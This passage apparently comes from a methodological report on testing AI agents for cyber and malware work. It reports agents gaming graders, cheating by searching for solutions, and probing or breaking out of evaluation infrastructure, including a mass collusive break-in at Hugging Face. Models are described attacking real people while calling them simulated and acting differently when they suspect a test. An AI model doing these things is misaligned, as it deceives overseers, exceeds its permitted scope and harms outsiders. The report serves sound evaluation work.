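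Of the 852 failed runs, 50% ended when the agent had spent its whole budget, 25% when it gave up, 19% when it reached a limit on planning rounds, and only 4% because of tool errors. The causes varied by model. Codex, a GPT model specialised for code, gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while Opus 4.7 spent its whole budget in 85% of its failed runs.

Benkraouda and colleagues then relaxed these limits. When they raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved four of 28 challenges it had failed, and when they instructed Codex to persist, it solved about seven of 47. They conclude that the agents fail more from a lack of competence than from a lack of resources.

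That conclusion may be premature, because a much larger budget might have made more runs succeed. At AISI's cost for Opus 4.6, $5 buys about 6 million tokens, and AISI found tasks that needed 10 to 50 million. This is only a rough guide, because the models and tasks differ. However, as in their renaming test, the researchers didn't rerun the same challenges unchanged, so the extra $2 may have helped even less than it seems.

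### Giving credit for part of a task

If every agent fails a long task, the completion rate can't distinguish between them. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten hacking challenges. In preliminary tests, no agent gained full control of any target, so the researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold, and gave credit for each one. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The study excluded models above a price limit, so this figure is weak evidence about the strongest models, even those available at the time.

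The checkpoints came from published solutions, and each challenge had a single intended path. The checkpoints work as long as agents follow that path, but an agent that finds another way in could miss several of them and still succeed. It is hard to list the steps in advance for a range like Zero Energy, where the builders planted no route.

Reveree shows how partial credit can mislead. Codex had the lowest solve rate of the nine models, 45%, but reached the largest share of stages, 62%. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 62%, and reached 56% of the stages. On picoCTF, the easier collection, unsolved runs reached more stages on average than solved ones (69% versus 65%), because agents often found the flag without a full analysis. A tester who ranked agents by stages alone would favour those that analysed a challenge thoroughly but failed to solve it over those that solved it quickly.

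Whether the score counts stages completed after a missed one also matters. Reveree counts both all the stages a run reached and those it reached before the first missing one. A run that completes the first, third and fourth stages gets 3 out of 8 by the first count and 1 out of 8 by the second. The first count is usually fairer to an agent that takes a legitimate shortcut, and the second is better for finding where a fixed procedure breaks down. Neither can replace the completion rate, so either one should appear alongside it.

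### Repeating runs and changing one thing at a time

Benkraouda and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and challenge once so that they could cover more combinations. That is reasonable for finding patterns across 88 challenges, but a single run is weak evidence of whether an agent can solve a particular one. AISI instead does ten runs on each of very few ranges. Testers who want to predict results on unfamiliar networks should generally do a few runs to see how much the results vary, then spend the rest of their budget on more networks.

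An ablation can show whether a tool or a budget limits an agent if the tester also reruns the old setup. Suppose an agent fails 40 investigations, then solves 14 of them with a better decompiler and 5 when rerun with the old one. The better decompiler accounts for about nine of the 14 successes. The tester should also rerun the investigations that the agent solved the first time, because a new tool can distract the agent or fill its context with output it doesn't need.

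It is best to test an agent at several token budgets, for example 2, 10 and 50 million. If its score is still rising at the highest budget, evaluators should report that budget and say that the agent had not reached its limit.

### Separating steps that agents fail from steps they never reach

AISI found that Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, so the failures don't show whether either model could attack the industrial control system. AISI could learn this only from the logs, because an agent that never reaches a step scores zero, just like one that tries it and fails.

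The next table shows invented results for 20 runs of a malware investigation.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Runs that completed it | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unpack the program | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| Decrypt its settings | 18 | 6 | 30% | 33% |
| List the attacker's servers | 6 | 6 | 30% | 100% |

The agent listed the servers every time it had the decrypted settings, so the team should work on decryption. The last two steps have the same failure rate across all runs because each run that fails at decryption also counts as a failure to list the servers.

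The 100% figure for the last step may be too high, because the six runs that got that far may have kept better notes or had better luck. To measure the last step fairly, the tester can start another 20 runs from a saved state in which the settings are already decrypted. If the agent does well from there but badly in full runs that reach the same point, its own notes or a crowded context are likely causes.

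Logs should also record why each run ended, because a refusal, a crash and a wrong conclusion are different problems for someone who wants to use the agent. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, until AISI retried them. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, so its perfect score is 11 out of 11 completed runs. Reviewers may also find in the logs that an agent completed a step by breaking the test's rules.

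## Finding scores earned by shortcuts

An agent that breaks a test's rules may still submit the right answer, and an automatic grader will usually accept it. An agent may also follow the rules but reach the answer without using the skill that the score is meant to measure.

CAISI uses the term *solution contamination* for reaching an answer with information that would not be available in the setting the test imitates. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a write-up posted online. Agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Unlike training-data contamination, solution contamination can happen with challenges newer than the model.

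Agents can also satisfy the grader without doing the task, which CAISI calls *grader gaming*. In one of its tests, GPT-4o had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. The grader checked only whether the server was still responding, so it counted this as a success.

Synthetic environments are prone to shortcuts because their builders have to put the answer in them. A builder names the hidden behaviour, stores the flag and writes the grader, and the agent may be able to access any of these. New malware has no flag, grader or published solution, so an agent that passed a test by finding the answer key has not shown that it can analyse new malware.

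Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on the setting the test is meant to predict. Analysts routinely look up known malware online, and attackers sometimes leave revealing names in their programs. A web search is therefore fair in a test of how well an agent handles familiar malware, but not in a test of how well it handles unfamiliar programs.

### How often agents break the rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as a model taking a shortcut to its goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. The label does not imply that the model intended to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

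AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it analysed attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the analysis covered 475 runs of each model. AISI gives the cheating rates only in a chart, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Across all five models, about one run in nine included an attempt to cheat.

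These rates count attempts to cheat, not successes, so subtracting 14.1 percentage points from GPT-5.4's published scores would not correct them. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. The rates are lower bounds, because AISI used a language model to find the attempts and the model may have missed some.

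*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether instructions reduce cheating by running 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention cheating. The standard version told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution elsewhere. The severe version listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

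| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

In the baseline, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them without cheating. But a model that cheats on a challenge may also be able to solve it without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in the baseline, 11 of them by cheating, and then passed 20 with the standard instructions without cheating. The baseline pass rate of 41.5% therefore overstates what the models can do by themselves, but excluding the passes that involved cheating lowers it to 26.1%, which is probably too low.

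"Cheating" is a harsh word for much of what the agents did in the baseline. They had web search tools and no instruction against using them, and 161 of the 167 cases involved web search. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted any search that named the challenge or competition as cheating, even if the agent never opened a solution. The resulting scores are still poor evidence of hacking skill, but the 33% rate is not directly comparable with AISI's rates.

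The severe instructions cut the web-search cases to 25, but cases of agents searching their own test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. That rise could be due to chance, since each model attempted each challenge only once per set of instructions. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass, so instructions cannot replace technical limits such as cutting off the internet or using unpublished challenges.

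### Auditing a test before release

Testers can look for shortcuts before anyone relies on the scores. While building SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues ran agents on unfinished programs with the real grader to see whether the agents could earn points without reverse engineering. In one early build, the internal name of a hidden behaviour was still in the program as readable text. An agent that was supposed to work out how to trigger the behaviour searched the program's strings and found the name.

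Spence and colleagues removed the name and added an automatic check that rejects any build with a similar leak. Without it, a later change to the code or compiler settings could easily bring such a name back.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this kind of audit. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to find flaws in a test and prove them by exploiting them to get the highest score it can. In ten popular agent tests, it found 219 flaws. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the tests without solving a single task. In some tests the agent and the grader shared an environment, and in others the answers came with the test.

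On four tests without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The ten tests cover areas such as programming and web browsing, so results may differ for security tests. The results also show what an agent could exploit if it tried, not how often agents do so in normal runs.

Someone testing a model on malware can start with checks that take much less work, such as submitting an empty report or one that calls every file malicious. If either report scores well, the grader needs to be fixed.

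### Reading the transcripts

An audit can miss shortcuts that agents find later, so testers also have to review the runs. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating. If 1% of runs involve a shortcut, a reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has an 82% chance of seeing none.

Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, but it tended to overlook signs of cheating in transcripts with more than 100 messages. They therefore added a text search for suspicious commands and queries. The model reconsidered whatever the search found, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The text search alone would not have been enough, because whether a command is legitimate depends on the context. For example, reading a flag file is the expected last step of an attack if the file is on the target machine, but a shortcut if it is on the agent's own machine.

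Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Reviewers need a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

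### Unsolvable tasks and planted shortcuts

A tester can also include tasks that no agent can solve honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this for programming by making the tests contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses problems from the same collection but lets agents stop and explain why they could not complete the task. For reverse engineering, a tester could use a puzzle program that accepts no password and tell the agent that it may report this.

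Results on such decoys don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, because agents may be more likely to break rules when nothing else works. In the most extreme case AISI describes, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Decoys therefore need especially strict isolation. They should also include easy-looking tasks, because *ImpossibleBench* found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier problems.

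Testers can also plant a shortcut and measure how much it raises a model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts one in the public part of a machine-learning task but not in the held-out part, then compares the scores. For malware, a tester could plant a revealing name in a program and compare the model's scores on that program with and without the name.

### Recalculating the score

Once reviewers have found the shortcuts, the tester has to decide how to count the runs that contain them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 60. Reviewers find shortcuts in 15 of the passes and attempted shortcuts in 5 of the failures.

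| How the tester counts the 20 affected runs | Score |
|---|---:|
| Accept the grader's result | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Count them all as failures | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Leave them out | 45 of 80 (56%) |
| Close the shortcuts and rerun them, with 9 passes | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Counting the affected runs as failures gives the lowest possible score without shortcuts. The highest is 65%, if the agent could have solved all 20 affected tasks without them. Leaving the runs out assumes that the agent would do as well on those tasks as on the other 80, which is unlikely if it took shortcuts mainly when a task was hard. Rerunning the tasks avoids these assumptions, but only if the tester has removed the shortcuts.

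How cheating attempts are counted can change a result far more than in this example. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* on software tasks, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

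### Checking the boundary of a task

A tester's statement that agents were isolated or had no internet access is an assumption to verify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the grader worked more than to steal the answers. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The counts are approximate because the investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and the data did not include all the activity. Isolation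 can also fail in simpler ways. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes a test environment that had live internet access although the prompt presented it as an offline simulation. Testers should try the forbidden connections themselves before the first run and monitor them during every run.

### Whether models act differently when they suspect a test

A model may act more recklessly than it would in real use if it thinks its targets are fake, so a test would overstate how often it misbehaves. The test would understate this if the model thinks someone is testing its conduct, because it may then behave better than usual. Both suspicions are hard to prevent in security work because many of the tasks are openly simulations.

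A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project while stating that its maintainer, a real person, was simulated.

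Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief caused the attack. They resumed the task in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. As they added more information, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The claim that the maintainer was simulated therefore looks more like a justification than the reason for the attack.

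The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2%. The later Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether their restraint came from better training or from recognising the test.

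GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Its behaviour is therefore uncertain evidence of what it would do to a real target, although the attacks were outside the task's scope whether or not the target was real.

All of this evidence is about conduct, so it does not show whether a model analyses malware more or less accurately when it recognises a likely test. Recognising a capture-the-flag challenge could help, because these challenges have a solution, whereas an analyst with a suspicious file cannot be sure there is anything to find. Assuming that there is something to find could also produce false alarms on clean programs.

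Counting how often models mention a test may not show whether suspecting one changed their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about the effect of such suspicions. In one, altering models' awareness of a test changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another, adding or removing written mentions of a test had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. Models may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

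Some researchers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use of GPT-5.2 with traditional handmade tests. In the simulations, three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, generally much closer than in the handmade tests. The study did not cover security work, where an unusual task may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from AISI staff's real use of a coding agent and ran them in an evaluation scaffold, to separate the effect of the task from that of its surroundings.

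*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that behave differently when they recognise a test to malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. The paper does not measure how often agents do this, but it recommends running the same tasks in several versions of the environment and reporting the worst result. A malware tester could change the machine names, the scaffold and the wording of the task while keeping the files the same. If the agent's verdicts vary more between versions than between repeated runs of one version, the score depends on the test environment, whether or not the agent recognised the test.

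## Checking against real systems and live use

Changing the test environment can show that a score depends on that environment, but not whether the score holds in real work. To find that out, testers have to run tests outside it, which tend to cost more and give them less control the closer they get to real work. The table lists four ways to run such tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

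| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems under controlled conditions | Whether a model succeeds when nobody has planted the answer | How it compares with the people who do the work now |
| Comparison with professionals | How its results and costs compare with theirs on the same task | How many alarms it raises in daily use |
| Silent running beside existing tools | Error rates and workload on the real stream of cases | Whether analysts would do better with it |
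| Randomised trial with analysts | Whether giving analysts the model improves their work | Whether another team or a later model would get the same result |

The public results below come from the first two kinds of check and concern finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The nearest equivalent for malware analysis is Microsoft's test of Project Ire on files that the company's other tools had left unresolved.

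### Real devices with nothing planted

In *FrontierCyber* (June 2026), Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, introduced a benchmark of real devices and software, including phones, routers and databases. Each challenge has a fixed objective, such as reading another app's files, and every run starts with the same access, tools and budget. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the agent where to look. It hides a flag that the agent can obtain only by reaching the objective, so Irregular can verify success without knowing in advance how the agent could get there.

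When a challenge has no planted flaw, Irregular doesn't know how hard it is. It predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, the defences and how closely other researchers have already examined the code, and sorts the challenges into four bands. After the runs, it recalibrates these predictions against what the models achieved. It also looks for partial progress. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's limits.

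Some challenges may have no solution, though, so a model that solves 20% of them may have found anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of the possible attacks. Recalibration can't settle this, because when every model fails a challenge, the results don't show whether it is very difficult or impossible. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would succeed against a system that has a flaw.

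The systems also change as their makers update them and flaws become public. Irregular therefore records each version of the benchmark as a dated snapshot and compares models only within one snapshot and at the same time. In one challenge in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, developers had merged a bug fix into their public code 55 minutes before the evaluation began. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the fix, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and had a working attack five hours after the merge. Real attackers also use public fixes this way, but it is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw, so starting the evaluation an hour earlier would have changed what it tested.

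GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard bounded tasks at least once, but only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%), so the bounded tasks poorly predicted how often it would fail on real systems. Solving a task at least once is a lenient standard, though, and on the bounded tasks about avoiding detection, the model succeeded in only 56% of attempts on average. The gap between the two results also doesn't measure the effect of realism alone, because the FrontierCyber challenges may be harder for other reasons, and some may be impossible.

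A later evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier rate was 10%. Easier additions to the set, newly public flaws or a better scaffold could each explain the rise. On the same challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing its 38% with the earlier 10% would make the improvement look nearly fourfold.

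Few other numbers are public. Irregular gave no solve rates in its first description of the benchmark, and it withholds technical details of some findings because the flaws may still be present in deployed systems. That is a good reason for secrecy, but without those details, outsiders cannot judge how representative the challenges are.

Containment is also harder when agents develop working attacks on real products. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI says a misconfiguration gave its models internet access during capture-the-flag-style tests that were supposed to be isolated.

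### Planted and natural flaws in one competition

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a rare test of the same systems on both planted and naturally occurring flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven automated systems combined language models with tools such as fuzzers to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. They ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted some of the flaws, and others were already in the software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives counts for both kinds of flaw.

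| | Planted flaws | Natural flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present in the software | 63 | unknown |
| Found by at least one system | 54 | 18 |
| Share found | 86% | cannot be calculated |
| Patches | 43 | 11 |

The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, but nobody knows how many natural flaws the 54 million lines of code contain. The 18 that the systems found would be 90% of the total if there were 20, but only 3% if there were 600. These finds show that the systems can find real flaws, but not that they find them as reliably as planted ones.

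DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave a total of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63. The correction raised the share of planted flaws found from 77% to 86%, although the systems had found no more of them.

The count of natural flaws depends on people checking the systems' reports. According to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, a specialist company received a list of potential bugs after the competition and had to verify them before telling the software's maintainers. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 distinct natural flaws, 12 of them patched, in *SoK*, a later analysis of the final.

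Patching allows a fairer comparison, because the success rate can be calculated from only the flaws that the systems found. They patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found (80%), but only 12 of the 25 natural ones (48%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The systems may have done better on planted flaws because the organisers modelled most of them on older, publicly known flaws, whose usual repairs a language model may have learned. Differences between the software projects may also have contributed.

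The 86% combines the discoveries of all seven systems, so it could also mislead someone who wants to use only one. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, reports 28 discoveries in the competition, of which six were natural flaws and 22 were planted, or 35% of all the planted flaws. Some systems also stopped working partway through the competition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking, and that a system which reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

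Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model, by running an ordinary fuzzer under ideal conditions. The organisers had intended some of these to be easy to find, so that they would mainly test patching. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which is better evidence of what the language models added.

The overlap method used earlier to estimate how many files contain a threat could also give a rough total for natural flaws. We can check the method on the planted flaws, because their total is known. Suppose one system finds 40 of the 63 planted flaws, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The method gives an estimate of 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which is too low because both systems tend to find the same easy flaws. An estimate for natural flaws would probably be too low for the same reason.

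### AISI's search of its own cloud

An organisation can also test models on a system it runs itself. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's research platform. The models worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real users or data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

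AISI used three methods: a coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

The source-code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". But an engineer who knew the platform found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had suggested or could not be exploited in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Sorting the reports needed AISI's most experienced engineers, so the review took the most human time overall.

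The other two methods both found a serious misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. Exploiting it required a chain of five steps, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find. One model found the attack using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth.

These costs don't include staff time, and AISI gives no count of findings, false alarms or hours worked. If the models had produced 200 reports and an engineer had spent 15 minutes on each, the review would have taken 50 hours and could easily have cost more than the tokens. The models found important problems in a real environment, but without those counts a reader can't calculate their precision. Their recall would be unknown even with full counts, for the same reason as with DARPA's natural flaws.

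The exercise also tested whether monitoring would detect the autonomous agent, which AISI's cyber ranges don't test because they have no security team watching. A basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm. More advanced monitoring flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't report whether staff could have stopped the agent in time.

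### Agents and professionals on the same network

AISI's engineers judged what the models found, but nobody carried out the same search without a model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared professionals with AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers tested six existing agent setups and two versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, and counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

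Each finding earned points for its technical difficulty and between one and eight points for its severity. These are some of the results:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
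| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with several models beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. However, the formula doesn't penalize invalid findings, which waste reviewers' time. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. Three other agent setups found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early.

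The study also shows that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to performance on a live network. On Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, and the percentages match 18 and 17 successes out of 37. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage there probably comes from its notes, summaries and parallel sub-agents, which help it manage long tasks but are hardly needed for short challenges.

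With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, 45.9% to 35%, but scored slightly lower on the network. Each setup ran only once on the network, so the reversal could be chance. The much larger gap between the scaffolds is more convincing, but it also needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

Some failures came from tools rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a graphical web interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. Modern browsers would not load the interface on an older server, so the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS exploited the server from the command line. A test would need both graphical and command-line tasks to reveal the agent's weakness and its strength.

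Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each one in at least one attempt. They infer that the agent struggled more to recognise where a vulnerability might be than to exploit it. Many bounded tasks supply this information, so their scores can overstate how well an agent works when it has to choose its own targets.

The test was still easier than a real attack in that the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. But it allowed less time than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and this made the work harder. The study is also a year old, and its models are far behind current ones, so its ranking is out of date.

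### Running a model silently

A model can perform well in a two-week exercise and still raise too many alarms for daily use. A company can check for this by running the model on live files alongside its existing tools and recording the verdicts without acting on them. This tests the model on the real mix of files, including broken ones and unusual business software, and shows how long the model takes and how often it crashes.

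Reviewers then need to check the files on which the model and the existing tool disagree, again without knowing which system flagged them. Suppose 300,000 files arrive in a month, and the two systems both flag 1,200 of them:

| Flagged by | Files | Malicious after review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existing tool only | 300 | 240 |
| Model only | 600 | 180 |
| Neither | 297,900 | unknown |

Replacing the existing tool with the model would add 180 correct detections but lose 240. Running both would add the 180 without losing any, but would also produce 420 more false alarms.

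The last row needs a random sample, as in the earlier search for text aimed at AI analysts. Without one, both systems' recall would look too high.

Silent running works best for a classifier, because its verdict on one file needn't affect what happens next. It is less informative for an agent that acts. If the agent would have disconnected a computer on its third step, everything it sees afterwards comes from a computer that is still connected. A silent agent also has to avoid revealing itself to outsiders, because contacting a suspected attacker's server to learn more may warn the attacker.

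### Randomised trials with analysts

Silent running measures the model's verdicts, but many companies want to know whether their analysts would work better with it. Analysts may ignore correct warnings, accept wrong ones or spend the time they save on checking the model's claims. Even an accurate model adds little if it catches only what the analysts would have caught anyway. Analysts could still benefit a lot from a less accurate model if its errors are easy to spot.

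In a randomised trial, analysts handle a randomly chosen set of cases with the model and the rest without it. If they chose the cases themselves, they might use the model mainly on the hardest ones, which would make it look harmful, or on routine ones, which would make it look better than it is. The company should choose the main outcome in advance, such as the share of correct verdicts within an hour, and have experts grade the reports without knowing which ones involved the model.

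Such trials need many cases. Suppose analysts reach the right verdict in 80% of cases, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 88%. It needs about 325 cases with the model and 325 without, if the cases are independent. If it assigns each analyst to only one group, cases handled by the same analyst are not independent. With 20 cases per analyst and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the formula for repeated sessions given earlier raises the requirement to about 635 cases, or 32 analysts, in each group. At half an hour per case, the two groups together would take about 635 hours. At $60 an hour, the rate that Lin and colleagues give for a professional penetration tester, that work would cost about $38,000, excluding the grading of reports.

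A study needs fewer people if every analyst works both with and without the model, because each analyst's results can be compared with their own. But what analysts learn from the model may carry over to the cases they handle without it, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

### Testing whether a benchmark predicts field results

Few testers can afford a field trial for every new model, so they would like to predict the result with a cheaper benchmark. To check whether a benchmark predicts field results, they need to run the same model versions on both, with the same scaffolds and budgets. They should choose the benchmark, the field measure and the scoring rules in advance. A researcher who compares a field result with 20 independent benchmarks across eight models, and reports only the best match, has about a 40% chance of reporting a positive correlation above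 0.7 even if none of the benchmarks is related to the field result.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 1 means that the points for all models lie exactly on a rising straight line. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is:

interval = tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3))

Here n is the number of models, and tanh and atanh are on most scientific calculators. For r = 0.8 and eight models, atanh(0.8) is 1.10 and the margin is 0.88, which gives a range of 0.22 to 1.98. Applying tanh to both ends gives an interval for the correlation of about 0.22 to 0.96, so the benchmark might predict field results very well or hardly at all. Raising the lower limit to 0.6 would take about 27 models with the same correlation, and more if many come from the same family and share strengths and weaknesses.

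General progress in models can also produce a high correlation between test scores and field results. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the top Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Over the same period, an AI system reached first place on a public ranking of people who report vulnerabilities, and attackers used a model in a real hacking campaign. Irregular reasonably treats these as signs of growing ability, but newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on a school mathematics test might have risen along with field results.

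In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws and one natural flaw (DARPA, 2024). In the final a year later, the counts were 54 planted and 18 natural. Both rose, but the final covered far more software, and two rounds are too few to show whether the number of planted flaws found predicts the number of natural ones.

One way to allow for progress is to calculate the correlation that remains after removing the part associated with release date:

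remaining correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here a is the correlation between benchmark score and release date, and b is the correlation between field score and release date. If r is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.9, the correlation left after accounting for release date is (0.80 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19, or about −0.05. The benchmark score then adds almost nothing to a prediction of field score based on release date. With eight models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.73, so the two scores could still have a strong link that release date doesn't explain.

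A better comparison reduces the effect of progress over time by testing models released at about the same time, or one model in several scaffolds. The GPT-5 results from Lin and colleagues are a small example of the second approach, and there the benchmark failed to predict the difference between scaffolds. Comparing two models of different ages provides very little evidence. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both FrontierCyber and AISI's Zero Energy range, but even two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time by chance.

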